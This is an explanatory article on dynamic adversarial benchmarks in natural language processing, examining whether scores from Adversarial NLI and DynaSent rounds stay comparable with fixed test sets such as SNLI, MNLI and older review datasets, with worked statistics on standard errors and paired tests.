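# Keeping dynamic adversarial benchmarks comparable with fixed external test sets

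## Adversarial rounds, fixed test sets and what "comparable" means

A benchmark is a set of test items with agreed answers that researchers use to compare machine learning models. Most benchmarks in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, have been static, meaning that someone collects and publishes the items once and every later model faces the same ones. A dynamic adversarial benchmark grows in rounds. People write items that the current model gets wrong, researchers retrain the model on those items, and people then try to write items that the retrained model gets wrong. This keeps the test hard, but because the test and the model change together, a score of 50% in the third round does not mean what it meant in the first. Researchers therefore often also score each model on fixed external test sets, which come from outside the rounds and stay unchanged while the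 rounds run.

The main reason for collecting in rounds is that static benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI's announcement of a platform for such rounds, reports that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST (handwritten digits), six on ImageNet (photographs) and one on GLUE (a collection of language tasks). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) computed an index of saturation from the top five scores on each of 60 language benchmarks and found it high or very high for 29. Secret test items made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Matching a static test's difficulty to current models does not keep it useful for long either. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026)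 describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan with a target score band of 46.9% to 74.6% for the models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public board scored above the band and only 29 fell inside it.

The other reason is shortcuts. In natural language inference (NLI), a model uses a passage (the context) to decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) is true, false or undetermined. Meta AI noted that a model can do well on SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, while ignoring the context, because the wording of the hypotheses reveals the labels. Similarly, "2" is often the right answer when a dataset asks how many objects a picture shows, but a person who sees that a model always answers "2" will quickly write a question whose answer is 3.

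### One round, step by step

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern that most later projects followed. A round starts with a target model, which annotators will try to fool. In the first round, the target was BERT-Large, a widely used language model of the time, trained on SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. Both consist of standard data, meaning examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

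Each writer then received a short Wikipedia passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis for which that label was correct but the model would choose a different one. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. For example, one passage reported the assassination of a Mexican journalist. The writer's hypothesis that another individual had "laid waste" to him was true, but the model classed it as undetermined.

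A wrong label would also make the model look fooled, so two other people checked each item that seemed to fool it, and a third broke ties. Items were discarded if the writer and checkers still disagreed.

The development and test sets contained only verified items that the model had got wrong, while the training set also included items it had got right. The test set had equal numbers of each label and included some items from writers who had written none of the training items, so that a model could not benefit from learning one person's style.

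Finally, they trained a new model on the new data and all earlier data (cumulative training), and this model became the next target. From the second round on, they used RoBERTa, a stronger model, and trained several copies from different random starting points. The writer faced a randomly chosen copy each turn, so exploiting the quirks of any one copy was less useful. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reported 38 rounds of collection on it across 24 tasks.

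### Scores and their sampling error

The most common score is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly. Question answering needs other measures because the answer is a stretch of text. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words by combining precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer.

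F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "chemist Marie Curie", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. In classification, the same formula applies to a single class, such as "hateful". Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of hateful items that the model labels "hateful". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

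All of these scores would come out a little differently on another sample of similar items. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and an interval of about two standard errors on either side covers the underlying accuracy roughly 95% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the case of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items: at 50% accuracy the standard error is 4 percentage points. With the 1,000 test items of the first adversarial NLI round it would be 1.6. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, the general form is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n. The US standards institute NIST points out that this error suits a claim about the wider population of similar items and is too cautious for a claim about the exact items in the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model has lost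 an ability is asking about the wider population.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the differences question by question. Suppose an old model scores 85% and a new one 87% on 1,000 items. If the scores came from separate samples, the two-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points and could easily be luck. But if both models answered the same items and their results differed on only 40, with the new model right on 30 and the old one on 10, the standard error would drop to about 0.6 points and luck would be an unlikely explanation. This pairing is possible with a fixed test set but not across rounds, because the test sets of different rounds share no items.

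### Why scores from two rounds do not compare

A round's test set contains only items that its target model got wrong, so the target is bound to do badly on it. The BERT model of Nie and colleagues scored 0.0% on its own round. The RoBERTa models scored higher, about 20% on each of their rounds, because a writer had to fool only one copy of the model at a time, but this is still well below the 33% expected from guessing.

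An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose annotators can ask only 1,000 kinds of question, with one test item for each. Model A fails 200 of the items. Researchers retrain it to produce model B, which fails 100, including 40 that A also failed. The round 1 test consists of the items A failed, and the round 2 test consists of the items B failed.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
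| Whole repertoire (1,000 items) | 80% | 90% |
| Round 1 test (200 items) | 0% | 80% |
| Round 2 test (100 items) | 60% | 0% |

Between the rounds, B's score falls from 80% to 0% although B hasn't changed, and A's score rises from 0% to 60%. Anyone who looked only at the newest test would choose A, which makes twice as many errors as B. If A and B had no failures in common, A would score 100% on that test.

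Bowman and Dahl's (2021) central objection to adversarial test sets, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, is that a model can reach the top of the leaderboard by making different errors from the target model's, without making fewer. They add that any imperfect model would fail a benchmark made up entirely of its own errors. They would rather repair static benchmarks, with better items and many more of them, and hold adversarial contests periodically alongside them.

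In real rounds, unlike in the example, the repertoire changes too. Writers drop tricks that stop working, and designers change the source material, as Nie and colleagues did when they added news, fiction and court transcripts in round 3. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that the resulting items may overweight rare events, and that annotators may focus on a few properties of the model they are trying to fool.

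### Model error rate as a yardstick

The writing stage also produces a model error rate, the share of annotators' examples that fool the target model. The rate is "verified" if other people confirmed the labels. If writers drew evenly on the repertoire, the rate in the invented example would be 20% for A and 10% for B, which is the right order. Meta AI even called the error rate in interaction with people the real metric for AI.

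Some evidence suggests that the rate at which annotators fool a model reflects changes in the model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes 20 rounds of collection against a fixed model and 20 against a model that researchers kept updating. Annotators fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate and the updated one less and less often. If annotators had only become more tired or more skilled, the rate against the fixed model should have changed too.

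Verified error rates are still hard to compare when the conditions for writing examples change. In the data of Nie and colleagues, the rate fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, then rose to 8.6% in round 3, even though the target model was stronger. On Wikipedia passages alone the round 3 rate was 6.9%, so the new sources had raised the total. They therefore say that a lower rate means a better model only if annotator quality and the difficulty of the contexts stay constant. Their limit on attempts per passage also doubled after round 1, so a passage on which the model kept answering correctly could add more unsuccessful examples to the denominator. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Kiela and colleagues report verified rates from 33.2% for NLI to 43.9% for hate speech detection, and caution that both the interfaces and the target models differed.

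### Three meanings of "comparable"

Someone who asks whether results from different rounds are comparable may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one does not answer the others.

To tell whether a model kept its score on a fixed set after an adversarial round, researchers need to run the models from before and after the round on the same items by the same procedure, and calculate the standard error of the paired difference. A clear drop is a sign of forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier kinds of example after training on new ones. The absence of a clear drop is weaker evidence that nothing was forgotten, especially where scores are already near the ceiling. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect a move from 80% to 81%, but that a move from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The procedure has to stay fixed because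 it can affect scores too. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that for models that use tools, prompts, memory and the handling of tool calls can all shift a score, so a difference between two results may not come from the models.

To check whether new and old tests rank models alike, researchers need to run a range of models on both. Two models are too few, since two tests would agree on their order half the time by chance. The rankings can then be compared with a measure such as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which presents a regularly updated benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports a positive correlation between its original and updated versions. The correlation is stronger for models' average scores than for single capabilities.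 This suggests that the versions rank models similarly, but it doesn't show that scores stayed at the same level, because the correlation would still be perfect if every model lost 20 points on the new version.

Adversarial selection makes even the ranking of models uncertain. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of four standard datasets, then ranked the same 18 models on what remained. The ranking depended on which model had done the filtering, and nearly every model lost several places when its own pretrained version was the filter. Some of this is noise, because the strongest filters left all models scoring between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, where a handful of items can change the ranking. Phang and colleagues studied only two collections of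 items that people wrote to fool a model and draw no firm conclusion from them, but the results suggest a similar effect. On rounds 2 and 3 of the adversarial NLI data, most models trained only on standard data performed at chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the same type of model as the target, scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the target model to judge how hard an adversarial test is.

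Putting scores from two tests on one scale, so that 60% on one corresponds to a definite figure on the other, requires linking the tests through either anchor items, which stay the same across versions, or models run on both. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected faults in a benchmark of office tasks and ran GPT-4 on both versions. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one, and because the model was the same, the eight points measure the change in the test. But one model shows how scores convert at only one point on the scale. Adding eight points to every score would put a model with 95% on the old version at 103%. A usable conversion needs many shared models or items, and an assumption about how an item's difficulty and a model's ability together determine whether the answer is right. Styles and Miller do not attempt such a conversion, and trust only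 comparisons between models run on the 2026 version.

### The Dynabench position

In answering objections to their platform, Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues called comparing results on a changing benchmark probably the main hurdle to its adoption. They argued that benchmarks change anyway and that Dynabench is designed for this. Their example was WMT, the annual machine translation competition, which releases a new test set every year. Researchers accept that a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation) from 2016 is not comparable with one from 2014.

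They were more concerned about what they called cyclical "progress", in which annotators concentrate on one weakness, researchers fix it, and the fixed model loses what it learned in earlier rounds. They proposed evaluating models on all rounds and on any good static test set, possibly giving older rounds less weight, much as programmers keep old software tests after writing new ones. Dynaboard, a later addition to the platform, made this easier by running uploaded models on every dataset of a task.

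The size of the discount, which the paper leaves open, can determine which model ranks higher. In the invented example, weighting the two rounds equally (as later work on emoji in hate speech does) puts B ahead by 40% to 30%. Halving the weight of round 1 puts A ahead by 40% to 27%, because round 2, which now counts for more, consists of examples that B got wrong. A fixed external set does not favour either model in this way, which is a good reason to report its results separately rather than average them with the adversarial rounds.

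Kiela and colleagues make concessions in several of their other replies. They agree that adversarial writing can produce unnatural text, and advise mixing adversarial data with standard data for both training and testing. To keep items from depending too closely on one target model, they propose using groups of different models, though they saw no dramatic differences between models in the NLI data. They offer no guarantee for models that do not yet exist, but hope that current models together are close enough. They also admit that adversarial data costs more, at about $1.00 for an NLI example against $0.50 for one from SNLI, but expect the harder data to last longer.

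The translation analogy is the weakest of these answers, since it shows that a field can live with scores that aren't comparable but offers no way to compare them. It also makes adversarial rounds look fairer than they are. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers now deliberately select difficult documents in three of their domains, which makes scores from different years even harder to compare. But they estimate difficulty from the source text alone and do not pick texts on which one particular competitor failed. Within a single year, the contest is therefore fairer than an adversarial round, in which one entrant is tested on examples chosen because it got them wrong.

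Translation researchers who wanted to measure progress across years had to collect new evidence. Human evaluation in the field had come to rely on judges ranking translations against one another, which made long-term improvement hard to track. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) instead asked people to rate each translation on its own. They estimated that the best systems for seven European language pairs had gained an average of 10 points between 2007 and 2012.

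## Adversarial NLI: three rounds checked against SNLI and MNLI

If a passage states that Socrates is a man and that men are mortal, a natural language inference model should label "Socrates is mortal" as true (entailment), "Socrates is immortal" as false (contradiction) and "Socrates is a philosopher" as undetermined (neutral). This example comes from Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020), which announced Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Nie and colleagues built ANLI in three rounds and scored each retrained model on SNLI and MNLI as well as on the new rounds, so their results bear on whether training on adversarial data worsens a model's performance on the older test sets.

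### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa (several copies) | RoBERTa (several copies) |
| Target's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, an older inference dataset |
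| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean time per verified example | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In each ANLI round, checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as for SNLI and MNLI. Careless labelling therefore does not explain why models do worse on ANLI.

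Some ANLI test items came from writers whose work never entered the training data. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored about the same on these items (31.4%) as on the whole ANLI test set (31.1%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on these items and 53.7% overall. BERT went from no gap to a 4.2-point gap. Because the gap opened only after training, a few points of the improvement probably came from the models adapting to particular writers, though Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible.

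### The fixed-set scores

The fixed-set check used SNLI's test set and MNLI's development set. Half of the MNLI set has the same genres as MNLI's training data ("matched"), and the other half has different genres ("mismatched"). All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
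| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| + rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| + FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| + FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| + FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
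| + FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that adding ANLI to the training set "does not harm performance" on SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa's scores fit this conclusion, staying at 92.6% on SNLI and rising from 90.8% to 91.0% on MNLI matched. But BERT's scores fell by 0.4 points on SNLI, 1.1 on MNLI matched and 1.0 on MNLI mismatched.

### Could BERT's fall be luck?

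Each of the three sets has about 9,800 items. For BERT on MNLI matched, the standard errors before and after training on ANLI are

√(0.867 × 0.133 / 9,800) = 0.34 points

√(0.856 × 0.144 / 9,800) = 0.35 points

If the two scores came from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of √(0.34² + 0.35²) = 0.49 points. The fall of 1.1 points is 2.2 standard errors, slightly more than chance in the choice of items would usually produce. The fall on the mismatched half is 2.0 standard errors. Across both halves, BERT lost an average of 1.05 points with a standard error of 0.35, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The fall on SNLI is only about one standard error.

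RoBERTa's score on MNLI matched changes by +0.2 points, with a margin of ±0.8 by the same calculation, so the data are compatible with a loss of about half a point.

These figures ignore the fact that both versions of a model answered the same items. The standard way to use that fact is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe for comparing two classifiers. It sets aside the items that both models got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the old model got right and c the number that only the new one got right, the test statistic is

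χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. BERT's 1.1 points correspond to a net loss of about 108 items. If the two versions made their errors independently, they would differ on about 2,340 items, and χ² would be 5.0. But they share most of their training data, so they probably differ on far fewer. If they differed on 784, for example (446 that only the old version got right and 338 that only the new one did), χ² would be 14.9. A paired test would therefore probably strengthen the case that BERT's fall was real. It would also be better at finding small losses in RoBERTa. Card and colleagues estimate that a paired comparison with a leading model on a set the size of MNLI matched has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.67 points.

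Neither calculation accounts for random variation in training. The same model trained on the same data from different random starting points will score slightly differently, and Nie and colleagues give only one score per combination of datasets. This variation can be as large as BERT's fall. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, trained a model on SNLI from three starting points and got 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%, although two of the runs stopped early. But Nie and colleagues trained a second BERT model on all of ANLI, with FEVER added, and it too scored below the original on all three sets (90.4%, 86.0% and 85.8%). The claim of no harm is therefore sound for RoBERTa, to within about a point, and doubtful for BERT.

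### Adding, swapping and training on ANLI alone

When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, its scores on the fixed test sets fell to 83.5% on SNLI, 9.1 points below the version trained on SNLI and MNLI, and 86.3% on MNLI matched, 4.5 points below. The gap is partly due to ANLI's smaller size, since it has about 163,000 training items and the other two datasets have 943,000 combined. Nie and colleagues see the result as a success for ANLI because RoBERTa scored about as well on MNLI as BERT did after training on all 943,000 items.

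The loss of shortcuts may also explain part of the gap. Nie and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on the hypothesis alone, without the passage. When trained on SNLI and MNLI, such a model scored 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI matched, compared with about 33% for guessing. When trained on ANLI, it scored 47.0% and 51.9% on the same sets. A model trained only on ANLI therefore has less chance to learn the giveaway wordings that raise scores on the older sets.

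Nie and colleagues also replaced some of the standard data with adversarial data while keeping the total fixed, to separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. In the larger of two experiments, ANLI replaced about a sixth of the SNLI and MNLI data. SNLI accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.3%, MNLI matched stayed at 90.8%, and the score on round 1 rose from 48.0% to 73.3%. In the smaller experiment, SNLI fell by 0.2 points and MNLI matched rose by 0.5. The changes on SNLI and MNLI are too small and uneven to support the paper's claim that the swap improves performance there too. They do show that a good deal of standard data can be replaced with adversarial data with little or no loss of accuracy on those test sets, as long as plenty of standard data remains.

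A more recent experiment by Boufouss and colleagues shows more clearly what happens when none of the earlier data remains in training. Their model takes as input lists of simple facts extracted from the sentences, instead of the sentences themselves. They trained it on SNLI, where it scored 89.2%, and then trained it further on ANLI only, after which its SNLI score fell to 78.2%. When they mixed SNLI data into the second stage, the model scored 88.7% on SNLI and did about as well on ANLI as with ANLI-only training, gaining 1.4 points on round 3 and losing 1.1 and 1.8 on the other two. These are single runs, but the 11-point fall is far larger than the variation between runs and clearly reflects forgetting.

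### SNLI-Hard and the stress tests

Since shortcuts inflate scores on the standard sets, Nie and colleagues also tested on SNLI-Hard, which contains only the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training moved its SNLI-Hard score from 84.5% to 84.7%, so accuracy held steady on the harder items as well as on SNLI overall.

They also ran "stress tests", which are sets of artificially constructed items that each target one weakness. The scores below are for RoBERTa, and are the matched scores where a test has matched and mismatched halves.

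| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |

The comparison supports Nie and colleagues' claim that ANLI appears particularly useful for antonyms and numerical reasoning. They say the same of negation and word overlap, but negation scores hardly changed and word overlap scores fell slightly. They tuned each model on the development set of each stress test before testing it, so the scores partly measure how well the model adapted to that test.

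The 18.5-point gain in numerical reasoning is still striking because it does not show up in MNLI scores. A fixed test set can measure changes only in the abilities it tests, and only about 8% of MNLI hypotheses contain numbers, compared with 30% in ANLI's first round.

### Retention is not transfer

SNLI and MNLI served as fixed external test sets, but every cumulative model also trained on their training sets. The check therefore shows that a model can keep its score on a kind of item while it continues to train on that kind, but not whether adversarial data helps or hurts on kinds it has never trained on. MNLI's mismatched half is a slightly broader test because its genres are new to the model, but its items come from the same collection procedure.

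In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained one RoBERTa-Large model on MNLI and another on MNLI plus ANLI, then tested both on datasets that neither had been trained on.

| Outside test set | Items | MNLI only | MNLI and ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (expert-selected phenomena) | 1,104 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 30,000 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,266 | 52.7 | 62.4 |
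| FEVER | 20,000 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| BIG-Bench (four small entailment tasks) | 3,324 | 64.7 | 71.1 |

Scores also rose slightly on three more sets and fell on two. The fall on Diagnostics is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, and the one on HANS is tiny. ANLI therefore transferred well to some new tests and did not clearly lower scores on the others. The gain on FEVER may be partly because both FEVER and most of ANLI draw on Wikipedia. A later inference study collected data over 20 rounds and used a test set written independently by experts.

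Liu and colleagues also show that a model can score much lower on MNLI and still do better on other test sets. Their dataset, WANLI, consists of items that GPT-3 drafted and people checked and labelled. RoBERTa trained on WANLI alone scored 80.2% on MNLI matched, ten points below the version trained on MNLI, but it beat that version on all eight of their outside test sets. They warn that MNLI "may not be a definitive signal of model ability".

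Models can solve much of MNLI even without its nouns. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from MNLI and ANLI items. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A steady MNLI score may therefore partly reflect continued use of shortcuts.

### The kinds of inference changed between rounds

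Nie and colleagues had an expert label 500 development items from each round by the kind of inference involved. An item could have more than one label.

| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and quantities | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| References and names | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Standard (negation, cause and effect, comparison) | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Word meaning | 13% | 21% | 27% |
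| Tricky (wordplay, implied meaning) | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Outside knowledge and reasoning | 53% | 59% | 63% |

For round 3, their text gives 17% for numerical items, but their table gives 10%. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled all 3,200 development items under a more detailed scheme and found that numerical items made up 40.8%, 38.5% and 20.3% of rounds 1, 2 and 3. The share drops by round 3 in all three versions, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

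Williams and colleagues explain how retraining could reduce the number of numerical items in later rounds. If the first target model is weak on numbers, writers will exploit that and round 1 will contain many numerical items. A target retrained on those items should improve, so numerical tricks will fool it less often and fewer numerical items will reach the next test set. The models' behaviour is consistent with the predicted improvement. On round 2's numerical items, the average probability that the target gave to the correct label rose from 0.19 before retraining on that round to 0.50 afterwards, the largest gain for any of the main kinds of inference.

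Their figures by genre nevertheless suggest a simpler explanation, that the share of numerical items fell because most of round 3 came from sources other than Wikipedia. Numerical items make up 39.7% of all the Wikipedia items, 17.2% of the news items and 3.5% of the fiction items. The Wikipedia figure pools 1,000 items from round 1, 1,000 from round 2 and 200 from round 3, so the round 3 Wikipedia items must be about 40% numerical, the same as in round 1. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and writers given such passages kept using those dates.

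Either way, scores depend heavily on arithmetic with dates and ages in round 1 and much less in round 3. Any comparison between rounds, even one that uses statistical linking, would have to account for the different mixtures of abilities they test.

Some items will also go out of date. One hypothesis, that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, was true in 2019 because the original film came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004. It is no longer true, but the answer key still marks it as true.

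### Other models beat the target on its own round

On round 3, BERT trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4% and the RoBERTa target scored 20.4%, even though BERT was 4.7 points worse on MNLI matched. On round 2, BERT trained on the first round scored 32.6% and the target scored 19.3%. BERT scored higher because its errors overlapped less with the target's. Its accuracy was only about chance on both rounds, so these results do not make it the better model.

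Retraining may not fully remove the target model's disadvantage. After training on all the data, RoBERTa, the target, scored 44.4% on round 3 and XLNet, a third type of model, scored 48.3%, although RoBERTa did better on round 1 and on both standard sets. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses that more examples alone do not fix. The 3.9-point gap is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

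Low scores on the later rounds also need careful interpretation. On round 3, the fully trained RoBERTa scored 44.4%, only 1.6 points more than a version that saw no passages. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the items are, but it also means that most of the gain over guessing could have come from wording alone.

### ANLI scores in 2026

Facebook AI claimed in its announcement that using rounds makes the task "impossible to saturate", since researchers can always collect another. The three published rounds have remained fairly hard for models even without new ones. In 2020, GPT-3 did little better than chance on them. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested models including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that none exceeded 70% on round 3's development set, while the best scores on some other inference tests reached 80% to 90%.

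In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported the following averages over the three test sets. The language models had no special training for the task. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and its scores come from the first 400 items of each test set.

| Model | ANLI average | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
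| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |

Nie and colleagues' 2020 RoBERTa model averaged 56.1% in the same tests, so it still beats two of these models on ANLI. Memorised test items probably don't explain the higher scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model and found many of the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI but few of its longer hypotheses.

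The models rank very differently in the two columns, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.05, or 0.36 without Grok 4.7. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and some MNLI scores are lower because the model tends to favour one label. But a small RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 87.8% there, well ahead of GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, which suggests that MNLI now measures familiarity with its style of item more than general skill at inference.

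## DynaSent: sentiment rounds checked against older review datasets

Adversarial NLI uses the same three labels as SNLI and MNLI, with much the same meanings. Sentiment analysis labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, but "neutral" means different things in different datasets. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they built *DynaSent*, a two-round sentiment benchmark, and scored their models on three older review datasets. After the first round, the score stayed about the same on one dataset and fell by several points on the other two.

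### The two rounds

Round 1 uses sentences from existing reviews on Yelp, a site where customers review businesses. To select them, Potts and colleagues ran Model 0, a version of RoBERTa trained on five existing collections of reviews, on Yelp sentences. They drew half of their sample from sentences that the model labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. These labels were not always wrong, since an angry review can contain a kind sentence, so five crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

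For round 2, the DynaSent team trained Model 1 on the older review datasets and the round 1 data, then put it on Dynabench, where workers had up to ten attempts to fool it. Five other workers then labelled each sentence.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Yelp sentences likely to be hard for Model 0 | Sentences written or edited to fool Model 1 |
| Training sentences | 94,459 | 18,535 |
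| Development sentences | 3,600 | 720 |
| Test sentences | 3,600 | 720 |
| Share that fooled the model | 47% | about 19% |
| Estimated human macro F1 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The human scores are deliberately conservative estimates. Potts and colleagues randomly assigned the five responses to each sentence to five artificial annotators, then scored each annotator against the majority label, so every dissenting response counted as an error. Nearly half of the real workers never disagreed with the majority.

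The drop from 47% to 19% is weak evidence of how much the model improved, since the first figure comes from a search for likely errors and the second from people's attempts to cause them. The round 2 figure also depends on what counts as an error. Kiela and colleagues give a verified error rate of 35.0% for sentiment, on what appears to be the same 19,975 sentences. Their rate is probably higher because it includes the 3,334 sentences (17%) that most workers labelled as mixed. Model 1 has no "mixed" label, so it would get all of these wrong.

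Adversarial NLI's test sets contain only examples that the target model got wrong. For DynaSent, Potts and colleagues also included enough sentences that the target model got right to put it exactly at chance, with an F1 of 33.3 in every class. Each model still scores higher than the other on the round built against the other. Model 1 scores 81.4 on round 1, where Model 0 scores 33.3, and Model 0 scores 56.8 on round 2, where Model 1 scores 33.3.

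### Scores on the older datasets

The three external sets are SST-3, Yelp and Amazon. SST-3 is a three-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews. The Yelp and Amazon sets contain whole reviews. Both models trained on the training portions of all three, so the comparison again measures retention. The figures below are F1 scores on the test portions.

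| Test set | Class | Model 0 | Model 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 (2,210 items) | Positive | 89.0 | 88.6 | −0.4 |
| | Negative | 84.1 | 84.4 | +0.3 |
| | Neutral | 43.5 | 45.2 | +1.7 |
| | Macro average | 72.2 | 72.7 | +0.5 |
| Yelp (25,000 items) | Positive | 90.5 | 83.1 | −7.4 |
| | Negative | 89.1 | 79.6 | −9.5 |
| | Neutral | 59.4 | 56.6 | −2.8 |
| | Macro average | 79.7 | 73.1 | −6.6 |
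| Amazon (325,000 items) | Positive | 89.4 | 83.3 | −6.1 |
| | Negative | 86.6 | 78.8 | −7.8 |
| | Neutral | 53.7 | 55.4 | +1.7 |
| | Macro average | 76.6 | 72.5 | −4.1 |

With 25,000 reviews, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 0.3 points, so the drops on Yelp and Amazon are far too large to be explained by which reviews were sampled. The small gain on SST-3 could easily be due to chance. On the SST-3 development set, which has only about 230 neutral sentences, the neutral score fell by 5.4 points and the macro average by 2.4.

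Potts and colleagues call the overall decline small and say it is to be expected if the new data shift the labels. They suggest it might even be unavoidable when improving in the direction they intended.

### What "neutral" means

Potts and colleagues converted star ratings to three labels by treating one and two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four and five as positive. For SST-3, they grouped readers' five-point ratings of each sentence the same way. But a three-star review may be mixed rather than neutral, such as one that praises the food and complains about the service.

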